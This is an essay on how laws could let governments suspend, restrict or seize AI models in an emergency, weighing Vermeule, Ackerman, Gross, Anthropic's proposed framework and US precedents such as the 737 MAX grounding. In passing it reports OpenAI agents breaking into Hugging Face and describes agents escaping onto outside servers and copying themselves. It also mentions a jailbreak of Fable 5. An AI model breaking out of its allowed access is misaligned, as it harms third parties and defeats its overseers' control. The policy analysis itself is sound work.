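In *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule treats constitutional rules as ways of managing political risks. He argues against what he calls precautionary constitutionalism, the practice of designing rules to guard against the worst that officials might do. The second chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, sorts the arguments against such precautions into four kinds, each with a counterpart in the dispute over AI.

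A precaution against abuse may be futile because the people meant to enforce it will give way in a crisis. Vermeule's example is the rule that a president needs clear authority from Congress. Frightened judges have often found that authority in statutes that were far from clear. A precaution may also increase another danger. For example, requiring review before the government can act gives a real threat more time to spread.

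A precaution against abuse can make that abuse more likely. Vermeule quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a government too weak for an emergency will seize the powers it lacks, and may not give them back. The use of an export rule in June is a mild example. Short time limits can also backfire. Vermeule suggests that legislators may grant emergency powers more freely when they know a stricter vote will follow, and officials might issue short AI orders more casually for the same reason.

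The last argument is that remedies after the fact can make advance precautions unnecessary. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes applied it to taxation when he wrote that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". Supporters of a fast AI power can make the same argument only if the statute lets judges review the first order after it is issued, because that is the remedy that would make prior review unnecessary.

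Vermeule himself argues that rule makers should weigh the risks of acting against the risks of not acting, and that the right amount of official abuse is above zero because useful powers can always be misused. He does not say which institution should do the weighing, and explicitly leaves open whether judges or legislators would do it better. His approach therefore gives automatic priority to neither safeguards nor the executive.

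Vermeule points out that precautions can carry a small chance of disaster of their own. This weakens the argument from irreversible harm, because suspending a model on slight evidence is itself a precaution against a worst case. Anyone who tells critics not to design the law around the worst imaginable president can't consistently design it around the worst imaginable model. In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, Jonathan Turley is highly skeptical of its approach. He notes that Vermeule calls one of the book's recurring possibilities, that limits on presidents might themselves bring on a dictatorship, "remote".

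### Officials who act from malice or panic

In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) concede that a president with bad motives will say the same things as one with good motives, and that outsiders often lack the information to tell them apart. This is hard to reconcile with the charge in *State of Emergency*, a hostile review in The American Conservative, that their book *Terror in the Balance*, published the same year, trusts presidents to have "unsullied" motives. But Posner and Vermeule think withholding power from an honest president is as serious a mistake as granting it to a dishonest one. They say Franklin Roosevelt understood the Nazi threat long before the public did and could not commit military help to Britain and France.

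The usual reply to fears that officials will abuse a power maliciously is that abuse hurts them politically. Voters and legislators can withhold discretion from an executive they distrust, and a president caught in a deception has more trouble achieving later goals. An official who shut down a popular AI model for no good reason would presumably face angry customers and bad press, and the president's party could lose votes.

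This reply works only if someone discovers the deception in time. Posner and Vermeule list six presidents, from Roosevelt to Clinton, who deceived the public or probably did, and admit that some got away with it at least for a while. An order against an AI developer may rest on classified tests, and it can ruin a company in weeks. The motive behind the June order is still disputed.

Publicity doesn't always deter officials either. When the president and the defense secretary insulted Anthropic on social media in February, they evidently expected their supporters to approve. An order may also harm people with little political influence, such as the foreign nationals named in the June order. And voters who dislike a single order will rarely change their vote because of it.

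Congress has been a weak check on other emergency powers. According to the regulation blog Notice & Comment, ending a declared national emergency in practice takes a majority large enough to override a veto. The blog counted 54 declarations still active, up from 30 in 2013. This suggests that emergencies are easier to start than to end, though the count does not show how much power each declaration carries. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* adds that Congress has not been using hearings and investigations to make these declarations politically riskier for presidents.

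Posner and Vermeule propose a better safeguard than elections: an honest executive can deliberately expose itself to consequences for abusing its powers. Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the war and navy departments, where they could have exposed a policy that strayed too far from the public interest. Posner and Vermeule also suggest independent commissions, more open decision-making, and strict liability for abuses. For AI orders, the government could show its evidence the same day to a panel with members from both parties, and promise to compensate a developer if the danger turns out to be unfounded. Neither step has to delay the order. Officials acting on a pretext would probably refuse both, so a refusal would give the public some reason to suspect one. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that a president who gains credibility this way loses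 some control over policy.

Panic is a separate worry because it can mislead honest officials. Posner and Vermeule (2004) replied to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet that public support for tougher security measures may simply reflect a reweighing of harms. Vermeule writes elsewhere that people can panic about government abuse as well as about threats. Both points are fair, but neither shows that officials judge well in the first hours of an emergency, when they have one alarming report and a deadline. Political consequences do little to restrain officials who sincerely believe in a danger, since they do not expect to be embarrassed. Aziz Huq, in the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, finds the book's arguments about panic cogent but still expects many readers to finish it with "a queasy feeling".

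### Does the argument extend to seizure?

The announced aims of the Kill Switch Act are limited to slowing or shutting down a system, and none of the endorsers asks for the state to take over a developer. The argument from irreversible harm supports this limit, because it relies on officials being able to undo a mistaken order, and a seizure is much harder to undo.

Seizure also adds little when the danger comes from a running model, because switching the model off removes the danger. Seizure might help if a developer refused to obey, or if officials needed the company's computers to hunt for escaped copies, but narrower powers could meet most of those needs. A court could, for example, put the servers under a neutral custodian or order engineers to hand over logs.

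A seizure gives the government the model itself, so it gives officials a reason to declare an emergency. A suspension gives them one only if they want to hurt a critic. Justice Robert Jackson saw a similar problem in 1952, when the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. In a passage quoted in *Emergency Powers and Youngstown* (2025), he wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation", and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

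Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power among the risks that a halt to AI development is supposed to reduce. A quick seizure on preliminary evidence could create that same risk, which would count against the power to seize under Vermeule's method. Because a mistaken seizure would do much more harm than a mistaken suspension, the same formula that supports a 1% threshold for suspension would require far stronger evidence for seizure.

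## The case for proof and approval before the state acts

A long or total suspension can ruin a developer almost as thoroughly as seizure, so if seizing a company requires much stronger evidence than pausing a model, such a suspension arguably requires stronger evidence too. Defenders of prior proof conclude that the government should make its case before it imposes any severe order. Most of them still want some power to stop dangerous AI. They disagree with the previous view about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain.

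### Why the burden should fall on the government

Every later administration inherits the statutes Congress writes, including administrations Congress would never have trusted with them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that because officials used export law in the June order, any administration can now use it against any lab that becomes "inconvenient", without demonstrating harm. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who summed up the Pentagon's earlier message to companies as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

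Officials who exaggerate a danger are also hard to catch. Checking a claim about a model requires access to the model and the skill to test it, and some of the evidence may be classified. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, complained in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that David Sacks and Anthropic had given accounts of the June dispute that could not both be true, and that nothing public showed which was right. He added that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Kristoffersen (2026) warned in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that the word "cybersecurity" can take the place of reasoning about hard policy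 choices.

A court may expose a false claim, but by then the company may have lost its customers or run out of money. It may also have given in, as Anthropic partly did in June when it promised the government access and staff. A government could gain control of a developer this way without seizing it, and the developer would have little reason to sue afterwards.

If all of this is right, later review protects a developer poorly, and someone independent should weigh the evidence before a severe order takes effect. American law already does something similar for some prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that courts presume the classic kind unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But they think a licensing scheme for model releases would probably survive a constitutional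 challenge, and that the First Amendment likely does not protect model weights. The doctrine is therefore a useful model for a burden of proof, though it probably does not give developers a right to that protection.

The danger of ruin is the best supported part of the argument. The claim about secrecy is weaker, at least for June, because, according to Krikorian, more than 80 security leaders publicly disputed the government's reasoning within days. Anthropic could also show Amazon's report to an outside expert, which it could not have done if officials had classified it.

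The case for a formal process holds even if officials act in good faith. Rasser argues in War on the Rocks that even sound technical evidence should go through a structured process, and that June's failure was the lack of one. But officials can prove that a model is dangerous and still enforce the law selectively, so the law also has to require a comparison with rival models that may have the same flaw.

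### Notice, repair and a comparison with other models

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, includes such a comparison in its proposals. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado wants Congress to create a clear shutdown power with written notice, a chance to respond and fix the fault, defined timelines and an appeal. Maldonado argues that companies should not lose a product because of "verbal claims".

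Maldonado's model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a software flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. Officials would privately tell the developer about a jailbreak, and the developer would have a set period to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. Regulators would go further only if that failed, starting with narrower steps such as blocking the dangerous behavior or limiting the most capable models to vetted users. Maldonado points out that the June dispute ended with a step of this kind, when Mythos 5 returned to roughly 100 vetted American institutions.

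The most demanding condition applies to closed models, which developers run on their own servers. Before restricting one, the government would have to show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same capability. If they do, Maldonado argues, the restriction adds no security and pushes users toward models that no US authority can patch or switch off.

Requiring officials to show that a capability is unique would be a strong check on pretext, because they would have to examine models whose makers they have no quarrel with. The requirement would also be hard to meet honestly. Krikorian cites a cyberattack simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in three. A difference of one success in ten tries is very weak evidence about whether two models are equally capable. Officials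 would need many more runs, on many more models, to show that only one has the capability.

The rule has a worse problem when several models are dangerous at once, because each developer could point to the others and the government could restrict none of them. It also doesn't fit loss of control, because when agents have escaped onto outside servers, the danger comes from what they are doing, regardless of what other models can do. A better rule might let the government act against a capability that other models share, but only if it treats all the models within its reach alike.

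### Anthropic's proposed power and its limits

Anthropic proposed a rule of that kind in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published in June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein notes that the essay came out days before the Commerce Department's letter. It was not a response to the order, then, although Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

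The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It covers four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report.

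Anthropic (2026) describes an option for blocking unsafe models under which a government agency could act on only four kinds of violation: the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly; or the developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found that the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. The agency could then pursue fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

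Anthropic asks for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards on the agency's rulemaking, and lists further limits on its power to block, which lawmakers could combine as they like:

- The agency could not impose a remedy itself and would have to sue for one. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could fast-track the lawsuit or allow provisional remedies, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.
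- The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on the listed violations.
- The agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. It could not favor or penalize a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's evaluations or its dangerous capabilities.
- A developer could challenge a remedy through expedited court review.

Together, these limits would probably have stopped the June order in the form the Commerce Department issued it. Amazon was not Anthropic's independent evaluator, so its report would have given officials little basis to act until the evaluator, or Anthropic in its own assessment, agreed that the jailbreak created a significant risk of catastrophe. That would keep officials from acting on an invented danger, but also from acting on an outsider's true warning while the evaluator is still deciding.

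The scheme relies heavily on evaluators whom developers engage. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The framework addresses some of this concern by suggesting pooled funding, cooling-off periods before evaluators take jobs with developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. It also says a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. But if it did, officials would regain much of the discretion they lose under the ban on acting on their own assessment.

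Anthropic has its own interests in the proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted they would draw accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic would also benefit from limits on a government that has punished it. But the equal-treatment requirement would protect its competitors just as well.

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials may use in that action. This could help a company contest an order. Without such a right, the order could deprive the company of the model it needs to check the government's technical claims.

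### Leicht on dividing the power

Anthropic's limits apply to formal remedies, but officials can control a developer without seeking any. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to take ever more control of AI on national security grounds, mostly because officials are alarmed rather than malicious. In Leicht's account, a scare leads to a sweeping restriction, protest softens it, and the softer version stays in place until the next scare. Once the National Security Agency sees models before their release, officials can delay one by testing it slowly. A burden of proof for emergency orders would not affect such delays.

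Leicht proposes spreading power and expertise among more institutions. Inside the executive branch, civilian agencies should keep a role alongside the intelligence agencies. Otherwise, as more information becomes classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act. Leicht also wants Congress to pass at least a modest law soon, and favors the FRONTIER Act. Waiting for a crisis is risky because laws written in a hurry often give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks.

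Leicht also wants expertise outside government. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research groups Redwood Research and METR took on evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse about an "underequipped and overconfident" intelligence agency doing it. Another model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence about a crash but cannot regulate airlines. Such an investigator has less reason to exaggerate a danger because doing so gives it no control over the company.

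Leicht concedes that these measures are not "government-proof" in the most adversarial cases. They can slow a gradual build-up of control, but a president set on punishing a critic could overrule the civilian agency and ignore the evaluator's report. Anthropic's requirement that the agency go to court would better restrain such a president, unless an older law lets officials avoid the court.

### The argument against any standing power

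Some critics don't want Congress to create any shutdown power. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* urges Congress to reject the bill in favor of mandatory red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system fail), stronger security requirements and clear liability. It argues that the bill gives the government's cybersecurity agency far too much discretion to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk.

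The article objects mainly on technical grounds, arguing that a mandatory off switch in AI agents that help run banks and power grids would give attackers a target. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The comparison is weak for models on a developer's own servers. Anthropic took two such models offline within hours in June using controls it already had, so a law requiring such controls would add little new risk there.

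The argument from abuse is better, and it doesn't depend on the Clipper Chip. A later Congress can repeal a safeguard, or a timid judge can fail to enforce it, and the power will remain. The power can also influence developers when nobody uses it, because a company has reason to hesitate before criticizing officials who can shut it down.

But the alternatives leave gaps. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it can't stop a system that is already causing harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Some opponents of AI regulation also reject strong liability. An article in Reason argues that strict liability would have discouraged the experimentation behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ordinary regulation can require tests and security in advance, but the state needs another power if a developer passes the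 tests and a danger appears anyway. Companies can act fastest by shutting down their own systems, but a company that is falling behind its rivals may hesitate to do so. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either companies or governments.

The most practical reply is that the government can still use existing powers if no new one is created. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* observes that, without a legislative framework, officials resort to "ad hoc legal contortions" with export controls and supply chain designations. Anyone who opposes a standing power should therefore also want Congress to narrow the older laws behind these measures, but the CyberScoop article does not propose this.

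Britain declined to create an emergency power in September, but fear of abuse was not the reason given. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government thought blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere. That reasoning is less persuasive in the United States, where officials can act against the developers themselves.

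### Does fear of an order reduce disclosure?

Abuse of an emergency power could also make real emergencies harder to see. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model has done something dangerous. It has good reason to tell the government if it expects help and time for repairs, but if it expects a shutdown, it can describe the incident vaguely, wait until it has fixed the fault, or avoid running the test that would reveal one. Maldonado predicts that companies may be less cooperative and transparent if the government responds with recalls. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) raises a related concern about Germany's planned AI security institute, warning that uncertainty about its mandate will be a disadvantage when developers decide whether to grant it access before release.

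These are predictions, and the evidence from 2026 is thin. In July, after the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) quotes the company as calling it an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The order evidently did not stop OpenAI from disclosing the intrusion, but Hugging Face had already detected it, so OpenAI could hardly count on keeping it secret.

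The events of June are a poor test of this effect, because Amazon reported the jailbreak and Anthropic was not punished for a disclosure of its own. If anything, the pressure led Anthropic to promise more disclosure afterwards. A better test would compare how often developers reported incidents with no outside victim before and after the order, since they could hide those incidents. Even that would be difficult, because hidden incidents aren't counted. The effect is plausible, but there isn't enough evidence yet to estimate its size.

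Congress could also make reporting compulsory. *AI models are escaping their cages* describes Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident, exempt the report from public records laws, and protect employees who speak up. These rules would make concealment riskier, but it is easier to punish a company for hiding what it found than for not looking hard. Fifteen days is also far too long in an emergency. Guaranteeing developers time to fix faults they report themselves might do more to encourage early warnings, at least where the fault can safely wait.

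### How much proof is possible in a fast emergency

The main objection to prior proof is that some dangers will cause harm before the state can prove them. Mark and Scher, who support restricting dangerous models, warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for the pace of AI. Defenders can reply that much of the evidence can exist before an emergency begins. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would already have examined the developer's models and safeguards, so a judge could start from a recent report. Maldonado's preference for narrow remedies also helps, because a small restriction does less damage if it is wrong and requires less evidence to justify.

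Prepared evaluations work best when the emergency resembles something the evaluators tested. According to the think tank CEPA, both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before release, yet Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak by the third day. Earlier tests could still save time by establishing what the underlying model can do, so officials would need to check only the new technique. They would help much less if an agent escaped from an internal test before any evaluator had seen it.

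Narrow remedies can also take longer than expected. A developer can quickly limit a model to customers it has already vetted, but blocking one behavior may require a new classifier. Anthropic took more than two weeks to train, test and deploy one in June. A filter on customers' requests also doesn't affect copies already running on someone else's machines.

Neither Maldonado nor Anthropic insists on full prior proof in the fastest and worst cases. Maldonado would put narrow remedies first "absent a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and Anthropic's provisional remedies could take effect before a court's decision. But an official with a pretext would claim to be facing one of these cases. Anthropic's version handles this better, because the remedy ends if a court doesn't uphold it, while Maldonado does not say who would decide whether a catastrophic risk is credible.

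Requiring proof first is much easier to defend for seizures and multi-year bans, because a short suspension can usually contain the danger while a court hears the case. If a developer defies the suspension, officials can quickly prove the defiance by showing that the model is still running.

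## The case for acting first and reviewing soon after

A third view holds that officials may not need to prove much before imposing a short suspension if it can contain a danger while a court hears the case. They could act at once on preliminary evidence, but the order would last only days or weeks, and they would have to prove more each time they sought to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order follows this pattern.

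### Why the timing matters

Supporters of provisional orders think the standard of proof should rise the longer an order lasts. On the first day, officials know least and a wrong order has done little harm. By the third week, they have had time to run tests and question the developer, which may be losing customers for good. A single standard for every order, such as fairly strong evidence and a two-day hearing, would be too slow for an agent that is already copying itself and too lax for a ban that lasts a year.

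The earlier threshold for suspending a model, C/(C + L), supports acting first and reviewing soon after. Suppose suspending a dangerous model prevents a harm of 100 (L), while suspending a safe one causes a harm (C) of 1 for a week or 52 for a year. A one-week order is then worthwhile if the model has at least about a 1% chance of being dangerous, but a binding one-year order requires about 34%. After a week, officials can also decide again with better evidence.

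This example assumes that the harm of a suspension builds up evenly, so it may overstate the advantage of a short order. If half the customers leave in the first three days, much of the damage comes before any review. The argument also depends on reviewers having new evidence to consider. If officials have only the same report after three weeks, and the judge defers to them as readily as on the first day, the developer has lost three weeks and nobody has learned anything. Supporters therefore want the government's burden to rise over time, so that an order lapses unless the case for it improves.

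### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the September 11 attacks, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman worked out a detailed version of this idea, using as his main example the power to detain terrorism suspects without the usual evidence. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) feared a cycle in which each attack produces repressive laws that outlast the panic. He thought a government facing terrorism was unlikely to be too weak in the short run but quite likely to be too strong in the long run.

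Under Ackerman's plan, the executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and consider the matter, which he put at one week if it was in session and at most two if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, the required vote would rise in what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", to 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. The emergency would end unless the legislature voted to extend it.

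A coalition with 65% of the seats would win the first vote easily, pass the 60% threshold, and fail at 70%. It could keep the emergency going for four and a quarter to five and a half months, including the executive's opening week or two. A coalition with 55% would fail at the 60% threshold, two months sooner. One with 85% could extend the emergency indefinitely, but it would have to win another vote every two months, and in the US Senate 21 members could block an extension.

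The 65% coalition might also try to declare a new emergency. Ackerman would let the required majority fall on the same timetable on which it rose, so two months after losing at 70%, the coalition would need only 60%. Read literally, this rule would allow it emergency powers about half the time. Ackerman's other main condition, that a declaration can only follow a major attack, should prevent this. But he would have judges overrule the politicians on what counts as major only in egregious cases.

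Ackerman expects rising majorities to change behavior well before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has reason to use the powers carefully from the start. Legislators who voted for the emergency twice can oppose it the third time without looking weak. But a president who needs those votes also has more reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, and require a public report within a year of the emergency's end.

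South Africa's constitution already has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, and every further extension requires 60%. Ackerman admires this but points out that the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats at the time, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. Poland allows an emergency to last 90 days, with one 60-day extension, after which it must end. Ackerman rejects this limit because officials will be tempted to break the law if the danger continues.

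### Objections to the escalator

The law professor David Cole argued in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that the plan might well end emergencies on time and still miss most of the harm, because many and perhaps most detentions would take place in the first weeks after an attack, before the higher majorities applied. By January 2004 the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its antiterrorism efforts. It had charged three with a terrorism-related crime, and juries had acquitted two of the three on those charges.

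The June order against Anthropic suggests that the objection also applies to AI. If Congress had been in session, Ackerman's rules would have required a vote by June 19, a week after the order and eleven days before the Commerce Department lifted it. But the president's party controlled both houses, and a simple majority would have been enough. The first vote requiring 60% would have come in the second half of August, long after Fable 5 was back. The later votes would therefore do little to deter an administration that wanted to hurt a critic for a month.

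In *This Is Not a War* (2004), his reply to his critics, Ackerman accepts that Congress will rally to the president in the first vote after an attack, and says later votes should be harder to win for that reason. He predicts that the rising majorities would end most emergencies within six or eight months. That may be soon enough to protect a country's liberties, but a company whose main product is switched off could fail much earlier.

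Cole's other practical objection is more useful to anyone drafting an AI law. Apart from three people held as "enemy combatants", the government made all its domestic detentions after September 11 without using any emergency power, so limits on a new power would not have affected them. Ackerman agreed, and concluded that the new statute must also repeal older laws that give the president as much power with fewer conditions. Similarly, even if Congress designed a very good provisional order for AI, the Commerce Department could bypass it by sending another export-control letter.

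Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, also law professors, preferred to rely on the courts. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), they doubted that repeated votes would restrain anyone, and in a phrase that Ackerman quotes they feared a "fairly empty political exercise". They also suggested that requiring a very large majority might push doubters to join it. Ackerman answered that this worry came from research on juries, whose members are new to the work, whereas legislators face competing pressures every day. He added that existing law lets an emergency continue when Congress neglects its reviews, while his plan would end the emergency. His argument also depends heavily on how often legislatures refuse to renew temporary powers.

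Two of his assumptions fit AI poorly. One is that emergency powers should require an actual attack, which he defends with the example of Indira Gandhi, who declared an emergency in India in the 1970s after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing. A similar rule for AI might have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it would not have covered the jailbreak in June. Like the Kill Switch Act's requirement of an incident, it also could not stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights.

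Ackerman also assumes that the state will survive. He says terrorism does not threaten the existence of an established democracy, and concedes that a nearly unlimited grant of power may be plausible when something does. People who worry most about loss of control over AI think it could be that kind of threat. If everyone could see the danger, 80% of legislators would probably vote to continue the suspension. But if the danger were real and disputed, 21 senators could put the model back into service. There may then be no other law that keeps the model under control, whereas the police still have the criminal law when a terrorism emergency ends.

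A less famous part of Ackerman's proposal fits better. After 45 days, even if the emergency continued, the government would have to release each detainee unless it had produced evidence against them that met the normal constitutional standard. An AI law could similarly turn a provisional order into an ordinary case, with a full burden of proof, after a fixed number of days. The outcome would then depend on the evidence about the model, and the legislature would not have to vote on a single company's fate.

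### Gross on breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, another law professor, shares Ackerman's worry that emergency measures will become normal, but proposes almost the opposite remedy. His article *Chaos and Rules* argues that an official may sometimes have to act outside the law to protect the public, and must then openly admit it. The public decides, directly or through the legislature, whether to approve the act or hold the official to account, perhaps with legal penalties. Because nobody has to stretch a statute to justify the act, it leaves no bad precedent after the crisis.

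Under this approach, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to announce in June that no law clearly allowed the order, issue it anyway and then ask Congress to approve it, which would have given Congress a clear question to decide. Instead, the argument was about whether using a model counts as an export, a question no court appears to have settled.

Ackerman's main objection is that lawlessness can escalate. Once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they have a strong reason to stir up public fear so that the public will approve. Gross answers that officials can't know in advance whether the public will approve, and that this uncertainty should make them hesitate. His answer is persuasive if the public judges calmly and knows the facts, but less so if the evidence is secret or the target is a company that the president's supporters already dislike.

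A more practical problem with AI is that a developer could refuse an order that officials themselves call unlawful. A court would probably side with the developer, and officials would have to use force or give up. Gross's approach may still have a place as a last resort in an emergency that no statute foresaw. As the normal way to suspend a model, it would work mainly on developers willing to cooperate, who might have agreed to a request anyway.

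### Act-first powers in existing US law

American officials already have many powers to act before anyone has fully proved the case. Some of the powers below come from Perez's survey of how the law stops dangerous activities. Congress created the grid power in 2015.

| Power | Who acts | On what evidence | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation emergency order (49 U.S.C. § 46105(c)) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Its own opinion that an air safety emergency requires immediate action | No fixed limit | The FAA, which must begin a proceeding immediately; federal appeals courts |
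| Pollution emergency order (Clean Air Act § 303) | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Evidence of imminent and substantial danger, when a lawsuit would be too slow | Up to 60 days, and at least 14 more if the EPA sues in that time | Federal district court |
| Grid security order (Federal Power Act § 215A) | Secretary of Energy | A written presidential finding that an attack or solar storm has created a grid emergency, or is about to | 15 days, renewable | The president, who must make a new finding for each renewal; Congress receives notice of each finding |
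| Emergency surveillance approval (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 50 U.S.C. § 1805(e)) | Attorney General | Facts that would justify an ordinary surveillance order, when there is no time to get one | Up to 7 days | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
| Temporary restraining order without notice (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b)) | Federal judge, at one side's request | Sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard | Up to 14 days, with one similar extension for good cause | The same court, after hearing both sides |
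| Takeover of a failing financial firm (Dodd-Frank Act, Title II) | Treasury Secretary, after votes by two financial regulators | The firm is in default or close to it, and its failure would seriously harm financial stability | Generally 3 years, extendable to 5 | Federal district court, within 24 hours and before the takeover, if the firm objects |

These powers differ most in what happens if the government does nothing more. A pollution order expires unless the EPA goes to court to keep it, while an aviation order stays in force. A grid order expires after 15 days, but the president can renew it on the president's own finding alone. The expiry may end an order that officials have forgotten about, but it doesn't protect against a president who is acting on a pretext.

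Emergency surveillance has an unusually good safeguard. If a judge later refuses approval, the government generally cannot use what it has collected, so an official with a weak case gains little by starting early. Suspending an AI model has no equivalent safeguard, because a judge cannot restore the lost time. Compensation could partly serve the same purpose. The grid statute lets companies recover the substantial and prudent costs of complying with an order when they can't recover them through normal prices. It also requires officials, as far as practicable, to give key staff at those companies temporary access to the relevant classified information. An AI developer needs the same access to fix a fault it has only heard about by phone.

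The financial power is the closest to seizure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, takes control of the firm and can dismiss its managers and sell its assets. Although financial panics move quickly, Congress still required the Treasury to go to court first if the firm's board does not consent. The Treasury files a sealed petition, and the court has 24 hours to decide whether officials were arbitrary in finding that the law covers the firm and that the firm is in default or about to be. The takeover goes ahead automatically if the judge does not rule in time, and an appeal does not pause it.

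This arrangement weakens the claim that an urgent seizure leaves no time for a court. But the judge examines a narrow question, mostly about the firm's finances, and is unlikely to discover a hidden motive in a day. An AI developer's accounts would not show whether its model is dangerous. The owners of a failing bank may also have little left to lose, whereas a developer could be very valuable when the state takes it.

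Review after the fact can also fail if officials reissue an order that a court has blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that blew up. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed because it read the injunction as covering only the original order. Perez adds that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A law on provisional AI orders would therefore need to bar officials from issuing a second order on the same facts.

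### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The best-known recent use of an act-first power is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, and the European regulator and others followed on March 12. The FAA was the last of the main regulators to act, on March 13. Its order took effect immediately and was based on preliminary signs that the two accidents were alike, well before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing".

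The order had no end date. The FAA lifted it on November 18, 2020, more than 20 months later, after Boeing changed the software of a flight control system that had relied on a faulty sensor reading. Regulators also recertified the design and required new pilot training, and each aircraft needed the specified corrections before it flew again. Perez emphasizes that the planes could return to service once the danger was shown to be gone, even if the accident investigations were unfinished.

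The case is good evidence that officials can responsibly act before they know the cause, but weaker evidence that the power to act quickly leads them to do so. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft without anyone's permission after the first crash, but it misjudged the danger and let the aircraft fly for more than four months, until the second crash.

Unlike the emergency powers in Ackerman's plan, the grounding also never became harder to keep in place. With a 60-day limit, the FAA would have had to renew the order ten times while the aircraft still had the flaw. Under Ackerman's plan, emergency powers end unless someone shows that the emergency continues. Aviation law instead keeps the aircraft grounded until someone shows that it is safe, which is fair to the manufacturer only if it knows what it has to show.

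### What carries over to AI

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing could work out what it had to do to get the aircraft flying again. The FAA had certified thousands of aircraft parts and designs, and had long experience investigating accidents and approving repairs. Engineers could reproduce the fault, change the software and test the result in simulators and in flight. Several foreign regulators had also grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, which made it hard to suspect that American officials had invented the danger.

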